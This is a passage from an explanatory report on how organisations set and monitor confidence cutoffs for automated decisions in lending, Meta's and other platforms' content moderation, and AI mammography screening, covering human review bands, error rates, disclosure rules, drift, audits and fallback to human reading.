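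Underwriters' incentives probably explain some of the difference. The lender had stricter rules for risky borrowers when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win business could offer them good terms just below that limit. Among loans just under 125%, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower when the machine had decided. Changing how the lender paid or supervised its underwriters might therefore make a wider band worthwhile.

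The experiment compared two separate processes, so it doesn't show how underwriters would have done if they had received only the middle cases. It also measured profit and defaults only on loans the lender made, which leaves out good applicants whom either process rejected. The borrowers were unusually risky, since the reported figures imply that nearly a quarter of the loans people approved ended in default.

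Costello and colleagues found human judgment useful in a different kind of lending, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. They studied 428 suppliers that used credit lines recommended by Credit2B. In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider for raising or lowering each recommendation. The total amount of credit did not change, but these suppliers moved more of it away from the machine's recommendations than the others did.

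Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider. The gain came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the machine had little information. Human adjustments made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. Payment got worse among customers that many suppliers competed for, although suppliers with the slider also received more orders.

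This suggests widening the band where data are missing, even for applicants whose scores are far from a cutoff, and narrowing it where the machine has plenty of information. It also suggests caution where staff are under pressure to win sales. The evidence is limited because two months is a short time to judge credit, the researchers did not register the subgroups in advance, and one of them sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The suppliers were also adjusting amounts, so the study can't show exactly where a lender should put its cutoffs for approving or declining.

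More recent studies of loan officers fit this pattern. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a fintech company whose officers make the final decision on small-business loans after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information that is hard to put into a model, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations. Reviewers' instructions partly determine how well they decide, and so how wide the band of cases sent to them should be.

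The mortgage data also bear on whether human discretion treats groups fairly. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The automated systems, which can't use race, did not accept 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. With the systems' findings, credit scores, debts and other recorded facts held constant, lenders were still 2 percentage points more likely to deny Black applicants than white applicants, and about 1 point more likely to deny Hispanic and Asian applicants.

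Lenders with stricter standards had larger unexplained gaps, but their loans also performed better, which suggests that at least part of the gap reflects risks missing from the data. More automation did not obviously help, since the unexplained gap for Black applicants was larger at fintech lenders. These results give little reason to remove the band in order to prevent discrimination. They also don't show that a wide band is worthwhile, because the data can't separate an underwriter's judgment from failed checks or written overlays. Stricter standards may also protect a lender from losses that the government would mostly have covered, while the applicants it turns away go without a loan.

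An older study suggests that removing human review can widen the gap in denial rates between lower-income and higher-income applicants. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, by Collins, Harvey and Nigro, examined 2,266 applications for home improvement loans at one bank in 1996. The bank denied lower-income applicants 23 percentage points more often than higher-income ones. If it had relied only on its own scorecard and denied the same number of people, the gap would have been more than 30 points. With only a general credit bureau score, the gap would have been 11 points, so the choice of score mattered more than whether a person reviewed the application.

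About 20% of the applicants scored between 195 and 210, close to the scorecard's cutoff. Among these, the bank denied 24% of lower-income applicants and 22% of higher-income ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in denial rates between income groups came mainly from applicants with scores further from the cutoff, so a referral band around the cutoff would have left most of it unchanged. The study had no data on repayment, so it can't show whether the scorecard's extra denials would have prevented defaults or only turned away people who would have repaid.

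## How platforms set their cutoffs, and who decides

When someone publishes a post on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, classifiers score it against separate rules, such as those on hate speech, bullying and graphic violence. A post can score far below the cutoff for automatic removal under one rule and above it under another. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a moderator above one cutoff and remove it automatically only above a second, very high one. If a post scores below both, nothing happens unless a user reports it.

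Platforms can also take milder steps than removal, such as demoting a post so that fewer people see it or putting a warning screen in front of it. For child sexual abuse material, Kayyali expects platforms to remove what they detect at once and usually to suspend or restrict the account. The score is only part of the decision. Meta's classifiers also take account of how severe a violation would be and how fast the post is spreading, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) by the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

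Meta handles some posts without a score. It keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have already judged and applies the same decision to every copy, so one mistake can affect many posts. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, and Meta's systems removed it across the platform. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

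### Posts that no reviewer reaches

Meta says it can't manually review every post that might break its rules. Its reviewers work from a ranked list and may never get to the lowest-ranked posts. In radiology, by contrast, someone reads every mammogram in the deferral band, and a backlog only makes women wait longer.

Meta ranks posts waiting for human review by three factors: how much harm a post could do, how quickly people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break a rule. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were harmless or only mildly offensive. Meta's systems now decide some reported posts automatically, so reporting a post doesn't guarantee that a person will look at it.

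Meta has not published how it weighs the three factors, but research from the company gives an idea. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) summarises a 2022 paper by Avadhanula and colleagues, who measure the importance of a post by its "integrity value":

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps a dangerous post from dropping to the bottom just because few people are likely to see it. Suppose a platform multiplies this value by the chance of a violation, sets the constant at 1,000 and rates severity from 1 to 10. Three posts in the band might then rank as follows.

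| Post | Chance of violation | Severity | Predicted views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video that may incite violence | 0.20 | 8 | 50,000 | 81,600 |
| Possible drug sale | 0.50 | 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Insult in a small group | 0.60 | 2 | 200 | 1,440 |

If moderators have time for only two of these three posts, they don't read the insult, although it is the most likely to break a rule. Its priority falls as it waits, because older posts usually have fewer future views left. Unless the system has already acted on it, the insult stays up without anyone deciding that it should.

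The lower cutoff therefore determines which posts enter the queue, but whether a person sees them depends on the moderators' workload. The queue models described earlier account for this by counting the posts already waiting. A platform that publishes only the number of posts it sends to review could greatly overstate how many decisions people make.

Meta has also started to shorten the queue with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes models that take posts out of the queue when they are highly confident that no rule has been broken. This adds another lower cutoff, applied to posts that an earlier classifier or a user had flagged, and gives reviewers more time for the remaining posts. The report doesn't include the cutoff or the false omission rate.

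### Extra review for some accounts

A high score doesn't always lead straight to removal. Under Meta's cross-check programme, which began in 2013, people take a second look at some posts that the system or a reviewer has marked as violations. The company's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that a ranking tool selects posts partly by the chance that removing them would be a mistake, the severity of the penalty and the number of people likely to see them.

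Meta also keeps lists of accounts that get extra review regardless of the ranking tool's results. These accounts include those of politicians, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. In October 2021, the lists had about 660,000 users and other entities. At that time, cross-check handled several thousand cases a day out of the millions that Meta flagged. Most Meta employees could add names to the lists until September 2020, but only a designated group has been able to since then.

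Under the cost formulas, it can make sense to treat some accounts differently. With perfect reviewers and a review cost of 2, raising the cost of a wrongful removal from 20 to 200 moves the upper cutoff from 0.90 to 0.99. Wrongly removing a health ministry's post during an epidemic could easily be ten times as harmful as wrongly removing an ordinary post. But Meta says it lists advertisers partly to protect its revenue, so some of the cost it avoids is its own. As a result, an advertiser's post can go to a human reviewer at a score that would get an ordinary account's post removed automatically.

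### Lower cutoffs after 7 October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza, users posted far more violent material than usual. Meta responded by lowering the scores at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was putting safety first and wanted to catch posts that it might otherwise miss where it had too few reviewers.

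In the 10,000-case table, lowering the upper cutoff from 0.90 to 0.75 would automatically remove another 60 harmless posts. In a war, harmless posts removed this way may include evidence of what is happening to civilians.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerned one of these posts. In November 2023, an Instagram user shared a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. Meta's system removed it for breaking the rule on graphic content. The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal because the classifier was highly confident that the video broke the rule. No person reviewed the video at either stage. After the Board selected the case, Meta decided that the video should not have been removed and restored it with a warning screen.

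An appeal decided this way almost always fails, because a score high enough to remove the post is still high enough on appeal unless the cutoff has risen. The appeal needs information that the first decision lacked, such as a person's judgment or the user's explanation. Meta has since let users give a reason when they appeal. In February 2024, it received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of the people appealing gave a reason. A third of those who did said the post was a joke, and a fifth said they had meant to raise awareness.

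The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it objected to removing posts of such public interest without adequate human oversight. Meta had not restored the old cutoffs by 11 December, two months after lowering them. It had stopped counting some automatic removals towards account suspensions, which the Board thought helpful but insufficient. The Board also pressed Meta to publish the number of automatic removals under each rule and the share that people later reversed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many harmless posts the lower cutoffs removed.

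The Board's ruling on a post is binding, but the Board can only recommend changes to a cutoff. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 of the Board's recommendations and committed to carrying out 80% of them, or to exploring whether it could, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

A platform can fix some errors without moving a cutoff for everyone, as Meta did after an earlier recommendation from the Board. Its nudity classifier had removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, even though the rules allow nudity for health education. Meta then improved how its system recognises words and other signs that a post is about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, this change sent reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. In effect, Meta widened the deferral band for one subject where it knew the classifier made mistakes.

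### Higher cutoffs from January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. He called this a tradeoff and said it meant "we’re going to catch less bad stuff". Meta also stopped scanning for less serious violations and began to rely on users to report them, so a post with such a violation may now stay up until someone reports it, even if a classifier would have scored it 0.99.

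Meta said that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It now publishes the share of its removals that were correct (their positive predictive value), which it calls enforcement precision.

| Period | Figure that Meta published |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% of removals may have been wrong |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half since the previous quarter |
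| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the changes began |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% of removals correct on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram |
| End of June 2026 | About 91% correct on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram |

The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The table doesn't show a single trend because the US figures are counts of mistakes, while the worldwide ones are shares of removals. A bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

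A platform may make fewer mistakes partly because it removes less content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta acted on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassing content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.9 million a year earlier. If 15% of the earlier actions were mistakes and the number of mistakes then halved, Meta would have avoided about 590,000 wrongful actions but also taken 2.2 million fewer correct ones. The share of actions that were wrong would have fallen only from 15% to 12%.

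On these assumptions, Meta left up nearly four bullying posts for every wrongful action it avoided. The change would be worthwhile only if a wrongful action did nearly four times as much harm as a bullying post left up. The estimate is rough, because Meta reported halving its mistakes only in the United States, and some of that drop came from waiting for user reports rather than from higher cutoffs. But it shows why a platform should publish its misses as well as its positive predictive value. Social Media Today similarly criticizes Meta for leaving up posts its systems could have caught and presenting that as a success.

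Meta's closest measure of misses is prevalence, an estimate of how often people see posts that break the rules. Between the end of 2024 and early 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because of the effort to reduce mistakes.

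Prevalence is hard to track over a longer period. Violent and graphic content reached 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes the latest rise to world events. But in 2025 it also changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples, which raised some of the estimates. In March 2026 it said AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports. A change in the figure can therefore come from the posts, the cutoffs or how Meta measures prevalence.

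### Language models as reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation during the next few years and that it would rely less on outside companies for reviewers (Meta, 2026). In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model must consistently do better than the existing systems in all tests before the company moves to what it calls AI-first enforcement. People still write the rules, handle the decisions with the greatest impact and make the final decision on appeals against losing an account.

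By June, Meta said that AI was doing 50% of its content review (Axios, cited in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, gives a target of over 90% for certain content formats by the end of the year. This target is a share of the review workload, not of the staff.

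If a language model reviews the posts that a classifier was unsure about, the deferral band no longer marks the cases that people decide. A platform could remove nearly all human review without moving either cutoff. Its coverage, the share of posts that machines decide alone, would approach 100% even though the classifier deferred as many posts as before. To find out how much human review remains, a regulator would have to ask who or what reviews the deferred posts.

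In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If reviewers were wrong on 10% of posts, a 13% reduction would lower that to 8.7%. The models also cost less and work faster, but they could still do worse than people on satire, unfamiliar slang or languages with less training data, where a second opinion is most useful.

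Some Meta employees think this is already happening. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their comments to the Guardian that the AI systems misunderstand nuance, especially outside English, and that some teams have only half their former staff. Meta disputes this and cites its test results. The employees see the cases that go wrong but may not know the overall error rate, and Meta has not published results by language that could settle the question.

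Appeals are also in dispute. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that people who lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Meta's promise that a person makes the final decision helps these users only if their appeals reach a person.

### Cutoffs chosen by customers and volunteers

Reddit gives much more control to its users. Each community has volunteer moderators, who can set up a tool called AutoModerator to delete comments containing certain words or report them for review. The tool's keyword rules don't use a confidence score, so the moderators choose words instead of cutoffs. A word that is an insult in one community may be ordinary in another, and the moderators who write the rules know the difference. But a keyword rule treats every use of a word alike.

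Smaller platforms can buy classifiers from vendors such as Hive. Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications* describes the default settings for its moderation dashboard, which sends an image or video to a person if it scores between 0.7 and 0.9 in one of the default categories. In Hive's example, the dashboard automatically deletes posts that score above 0.9. Customers can change these numbers for each category, but a change affects only new posts.

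If the scores were calibrated and reviewers made no mistakes, sending posts scored from 0.7 to 0.9 to reviewers would imply that a missed violation is about 1.4 times as bad as having to review a post, and a wrongful deletion 10 times as bad. A post scored 0.65 would probably break the rules but would stay up without review. That might suit an adult forum, but a site for children would presumably want a much lower cutoff. Hive's documentation gives no reasons for these cutoffs and no error rates, so a customer would have to test them on its own posts.

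Hive's text classifier sends posts to people based on severity rather than doubt. It rates each type of violation from 0 (harmless) to 3 (most severe). By default, only a 3 counts as a violation, and a 1 or 2 goes to a reviewer. A comment that is clearly a mild insult therefore goes to a reviewer even if the classifier is certain about it. This makes sense if the customer hasn't decided how much rudeness to allow, but it uses reviewers' time on posts that a clearer rule could settle. The classifier rates spam only 0 or 3, so by default it sends no posts to reviewers for spam.

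### Research on where to trust a classifier

Avadhanula and colleagues worked on a problem that affects any fixed cutoff on a platform, which is that new slang, scams and news events keep changing what a score means. Meta has many models that can flag a post, and the most reliable one this month may be less reliable the next. Their method combines the models' scores into one, and adjusts how much each score counts as reviewers decide more posts. In the summary given by *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, the relationship is

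y = βx + ε

Here x is a model's score, y is positive if the post should come down, β is how much the score currently counts, and ε is random error. The system estimates β by linear regression. It needs to do this with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that mostly uses its best current estimates but sometimes tries less certain options to learn about them. Otherwise, the system might never get the reviews it needs to correct a wrong estimate, as in the earlier simulation of a review queue.

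Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta has deployed the method at scale. The method keeps the ranking up to date without anyone resetting each model by hand, but people still have to decide how severe each kind of violation is and how many posts to review.

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, studied whether people can identify the kinds of post on which a classifier is reliable. They had seen the need for this when they ran a version of their model on one Reddit community and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

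The model was trained on Wikipedia comments, then tested on other Wikipedia comments and on Reddit comments. On Reddit, even when the cutoff was raised to 0.93, only 58% of the comments the model flagged were toxic. Its scores were too unreliable on material unlike its training data for any practical cutoff to work well.

Lai and colleagues then recruited 240 people online who did not work as moderators. Most of them could search for a word, see how the model had classified the comments containing it, and decide whether to trust the model on such comments. A rule for the word "you", for example, would make the system act on a comment only if it contained "you" and the model classified it as toxic. The rest wrote ordinary keyword rules, which flag every comment containing a given word.

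The participants' rules made the model's flags more accurate on both sites. On Wikipedia, combining the rules with the model also beat ordinary keyword rules. "You" worked well as a keyword there because the model could usually distinguish a personal attack from a harmless use of the word. On Reddit, where the model was weaker, the combination was no better than keywords alone. Some participants also saw a list of the words the model relied on most, which helped them write rules faster. But on Reddit their rules were less accurate as a set, perhaps because the list led them to choose common swear words that people there also use in harmless comments.

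The experiment suggests that moderators can sometimes improve a classifier more by choosing where to use it than by moving its cutoff. It provides less evidence about missed violations, because the system ignored every comment that no rule covered. The payment scheme penalized a wrongly flagged comment as much as it rewarded a correctly flagged one, so a platform with different priorities would want different rules.

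### What platforms have to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Users can complain about a moderation decision, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. An automatic rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa case would not meet this requirement. The Act doesn't require a person to make the first decision to remove a post.

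Classifiers can be very inaccurate in a particular language. Kayyali cites leaked documents from 2020, according to which Facebook's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. Many people in the EU use Arabic, but the Act's breakdown need not cover it because it is not an official EU language.

Platforms can also choose flattering measures. Kayyali warns that a platform claiming to be "99% accurate" might mean any of several things. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. Meta's worldwide precision figure is more informative, but it covers all removals, so it doesn't separate automatic errors from reviewers' errors. Meta has also moved from quarterly to half-yearly enforcement reports, partly to match the Act's timetable.

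In the UK, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act. In its first codes of practice on illegal content, published in December 2024, Ofcom asks certain services to compare images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This matching also needs a cutoff for how similar two images must be to count as a match. Ofcom asks services to balance false matches and missed ones appropriately and to have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches, but it leaves the numbers to each service.

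Neither law makes platforms publish their cutoffs, and Meta's public documents describe them only in general terms.

| System | Public | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's automatic removal | When Meta lowered or raised its cutoffs | The cutoffs for each rule |
| Meta's review queue | The three ranking factors | Their weights and the share of posts that nobody reads |
| Meta's language models | That they clear some posts from the queue | The confidence they need and how many violations they miss |
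| Hive's dashboard | The default review band | The bands that customers actually use |

Platforms have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since spammers who knew a cutoff might try to stay just below it. But spammers can't normally see a post's score, and they can already learn a lot by posting variations and watching which ones stay up. Other people would also learn little from the cutoff without knowing how scores relate to real violations. Publishing the error rates on each side of the band, by rule and language, would probably inform users and regulators better than publishing the cutoffs, and help spammers less.

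## Checking and resetting the cutoffs after deployment

An organisation sets its cutoffs using past cases, but later cases may differ. Drift is a change in cases, equipment or behaviour that alters what a given score means. If the cutoffs stay the same when drift occurs, the system's error rate moves away from the one the organisation chose.

New equipment can cause very large shifts in recall rates. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK screening programme where a vendor's preset cutoff would have recalled 48.3% of women, which local calibration reduced to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines also roughly tripled recalls, so the programme needed a separate cutoff for each software version. Other programmes may face similar problems. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found a range of image-processing settings and software versions across 498 machines, most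 of those used in UK breast screening, but did not measure their effect on AI scores.

An update to the classifier can be harder to notice. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian exams. A programme that cleared every exam scored 1 to 7 would have cleared 68% of all exams with either version. But the older version would have cleared 32 of the cancers that radiologists found, and the newer one only 10. Interval cancers among the cleared exams rose slightly, from 61 to 67. This update was an improvement overall, but anyone tracking only the share of exams cleared would have seen no change, and could miss a harmful update in the same way.

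Doubling the number of positive cases nearly doubled the false omission rate in the earlier 10,000-case example, and such a change is just as hard to see. Suppose a system sends 95% of cancers to radiologists (its sensitivity) and clears 60% of exams without cancer (its specificity). The table shows what happens among 10,000 women if cancer becomes twice as common but the system works as before.

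| | Prevalence 0.6% | Prevalence 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 60 | 120 |
| Cancers cleared | 3 | 6 |
| Exams without cancer cleared | 5,964 | 5,928 |
| False omission rate | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Share of all exams cleared | 59.7% | 59.3% |

With prevalence π, sensitivity s and specificity t, the general formula is

false omission rate = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)t)

If only the prevalence has changed, operators can correct the cutoffs with arithmetic. When positive cases double at every score and negative cases stay the same, the odds that a case is positive double at each score. A case scored 0.10 then has an 18% chance of being positive, and cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90 should move to about 0.053 and 0.818 on the old scale. This correction works only if the new positives look like the old ones, which they probably don't if a new scam has caused the rise.

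People also adapt to the system. Spammers reword posts until they stay up, and loan applicants may learn to pay off a credit card just before they apply. Reviewers change too, as the radiologists looking for blood clots did, so the best band of scores to defer can shift even when every score is still calibrated.

### What each zone reveals

To check whether a cutoff still works, an organisation needs the true answers for recent cases. Whether and when it gets them depends on what the system did with each case.

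| Decision | Breast screening | Lending | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Cancers that appear later | Whether the borrower repays | Reports from users |
| Deferred | The radiologist's decision, then test results for recalled women | The underwriter's decision, then repayment if there is a loan | The moderator's decision |
| Acted on | Test results, usually within weeks | Nothing | Appeals from some users |

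The people running a screening programme soon find out which alarms were false, but they may wait years to find out which cases it missed. Lenders have the opposite problem, since they see every default on the loans they make but never find out whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

Reviewed cases supply most of the quick answers, but a lender that recalibrates from them can misjudge the risk of default. Suppose 1,000 deferred applicants with the same score each have a 10% chance of default, and underwriters decline half of those who would default and approve 80% of the others. The lender makes 770 loans and sees 50 defaults, or 6.5%. That is below the break-even rate of 7.0% in the earlier example, so the lender might start approving everyone with this score automatically. The default rate would then be 10%, and the lender would lose an average of 130 on each loan.

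A lender can avoid this by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally decline. In the same example, if 12% of them default, 100 such loans cost about 21,600, an average of 216 each. The estimated default rate would still have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Hospitals can get a second opinion on scans that the system has cleared, but they can't ignore a suspicious scan to see what happens.

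### Silent running and the NHS recalibration

In silent running, a system scores new cases as they arrive without affecting any decision. Google's mammography system shows why this is useful even after a large test on past cases. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first ran it on exams from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services, as part of the AIMS programme. The AI found 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly passed 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the first reader.

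They then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites belonging to two of those services, where it scored 9,266 exams in the winter of 2023–24. The starting cutoffs came from exams taken around 2016. They wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader, and expected arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. In the first two weeks, the AI's recall rate was well outside the target.

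| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader, before the reset | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, before the reset | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, after the reset | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The study team, which combined Google employees with NHS and university researchers, reset both cutoffs using the new exams. The AI's recall rate fell by 4.6 percentage points at the first service and 2.3 at the second. After that, only the first service met the recall target, because the AI's recall rate at the second was still 5.3 points above the human reader's. Recall rates varied a lot from week to week, so the new cutoffs may not explain the whole change.

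Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the eight years between the two sets of exams. The services had new machines, and in the study of past exams the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model but 6.3% on an older one. Human readers had also become more specific, and the mix of cases had changed. The AI still ranked exams about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so moving the cutoff could help. Kelly and colleagues expect that a large change in imaging might require retraining the model instead.

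The team used recall rates because they were available within two weeks. The 3,678 exams before the reset gave little information about missed cancers because, at this study's detection rate, they would have included only about 29 cancers found at screening.

### Audits of automatic decisions

Once radiologists stop reading cleared exams, a hospital can no longer check those exams in the usual way, by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI labels normal. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays will become less sure of what normal looks like, and adding the sample to their worklists would help prevent this. The radiologists shouldn't know which X-rays are in the sample,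 because a normal tag may make them less careful, as it may have done in PRAIM.

The size of a useful audit depends on how rare misses are. In the 10,000-case table, 2% of cleared cases are positive, so a random sample of 300 cleared cases would contain about six misses. If the rate doubled, it would contain about 12, and a platform checking 300 posts a month would probably notice within a month or two. But with a false omission rate of 0.05%, as in the screening example above, checking 300 exams a month would find about one miss every seven months, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years. Screening programmes therefore need to pool audits from many sites and link their records to cancer registries.

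Audits should also cover automatic actions. A platform that waits for appeals learns only about the removals that users appeal, but it can estimate the positive predictive value for all removals by reviewing a random sample of removed posts.

### Statistical alarms

An alarm that doesn't need the true answers can catch a problem sooner than an audit. In *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking whether the images and scores stay stable over time, and how far the scores have moved from their distribution at launch. In their example of one scanner, a software update in week 6 pushes the shift in scores over its limit in week 7. Staff pause the AI, fix an error in how the images are prepared for it, retest it and restart it, and the scores are back to normal by week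 10. Moving the cutoff would have been the wrong fix, since the fault was in how the images were prepared.

The limits usually come from statistical process control, a manufacturing method that defines a normal range of variation, as *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 women a week and normally recalls 5% of them. Chance alone gives this rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at 7.1%. If the true rate rose to 6%, the alarm would take about 13 weeks on average to go off.

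A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can detect small, lasting changes faster. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier studies that used such charts to monitor medical AI. Each week, the chart updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's recall rate − 5.5)

The 5.5 is the normal rate of 5 plus 0.5 to allow for chance. With an alarm at a total of 3, a rise to 6% would take about seven weeks to detect, and false alarms would be rarer than with the simple limit.

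Neither alarm would catch the doubling of cancer prevalence described above, because the share of exams cleared hardly changes. A sudden rise in recalls could be a correct response to more cancer, so whoever responds to an alarm should find the cause before changing a cutoff.

### Returning to full human review

The safest response to a serious alarm is to stop making automatic decisions until someone has found the cause. Vara says it has built this response into its certified product that clears mammograms without a radiologist. The product's monitor, ATMON, tracks each site's operating point, changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and rates of recall and cancer detection. If these signals move outside defined limits, the site returns to full radiologist reading. The company says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019, but its description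 omits the limits and how often sites have crossed them.

If a site tracked ten independent signals every day and set each alarm limit at three standard deviations, it would have a false alarm about every 37 days. Wider limits would cause fewer false alarms but let more real problems continue.

The cancer detection rate is also a weak check on the exams that matter most, those the software classes as normal. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found 23 cancers per 100,000 such exams. If a change in the software doubled that figure and nobody read those exams, the site's total detection rate would fall by only about another 2%, which would be very hard to distinguish from chance. Random audits of cleared exams would be a more direct check, but Vara's description does not mention them.

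A fallback to human review also needs staff. Suppose a site screens 1,000 women a week, clears 57% of the exams automatically and has two radiologists read each of the rest. Returning to full double reading would raise weekly readings from 860 to 2,000. If the site had already cut its radiologists' hours to match the lower number, it would have a backlog. A large platform can't have people review every post, so a realistic fallback might be to raise the upper cutoff or demote posts instead of removing them.

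Someone also needs the authority to trigger the fallback. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that health systems often lack clear accountability for individual AI tools. It recommends deciding in advance who reviews the monitoring results, who makes the final safety decisions and how to pause a tool in an emergency.

### Separate cutoffs for different machines

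If scores differ between machines, one cutoff can be too strict for some and too loose for others. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 Swiss screening exams from three models of machine. A single cutoff of 23 out of 100 flagged 23.5% of exams from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machines. The Philips machines produced a quarter of the exams but accounted for 12 of the 16 screen-detected cancers that the AI missed.

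Separate cutoffs of 37 for Siemens, 16 for Philips and 30 for GE reduced the share of exams flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%. They also raised the number of screen-detected cancers flagged from 99 to 101, out of 115. But the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machines. Changing the cutoff doesn't change how the AI ranks exams, so if it ranks them poorly on some machine, Blum and colleagues say a programme may have to stop using it there. Blum and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same exams they used to measure the results, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

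Separate cutoffs can also confuse people who see the scores. An exam with a score of 20 would be flagged if it came from a Philips machine but not from a Siemens or GE one, and the same radiologist may read all three. Each cutoff needs its own data. With three machines and two software versions, certifying a false omission rate of 0.1% for every combination would take about 18,000 cleared exams without a miss, instead of about 3,000 for a single cutoff.

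The calibration exams also have to come from the population the system will screen. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish exams. Applying a cutoff set on GE images to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Applying a cutoff set on Philips images to GE images reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. Cutoffs based only on women in their forties raised false positives among all women by 130% to 232%. A programme that extends screening to new age groups should therefore check its cutoffs even if its machines stay the same.

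### Unequal effects across groups

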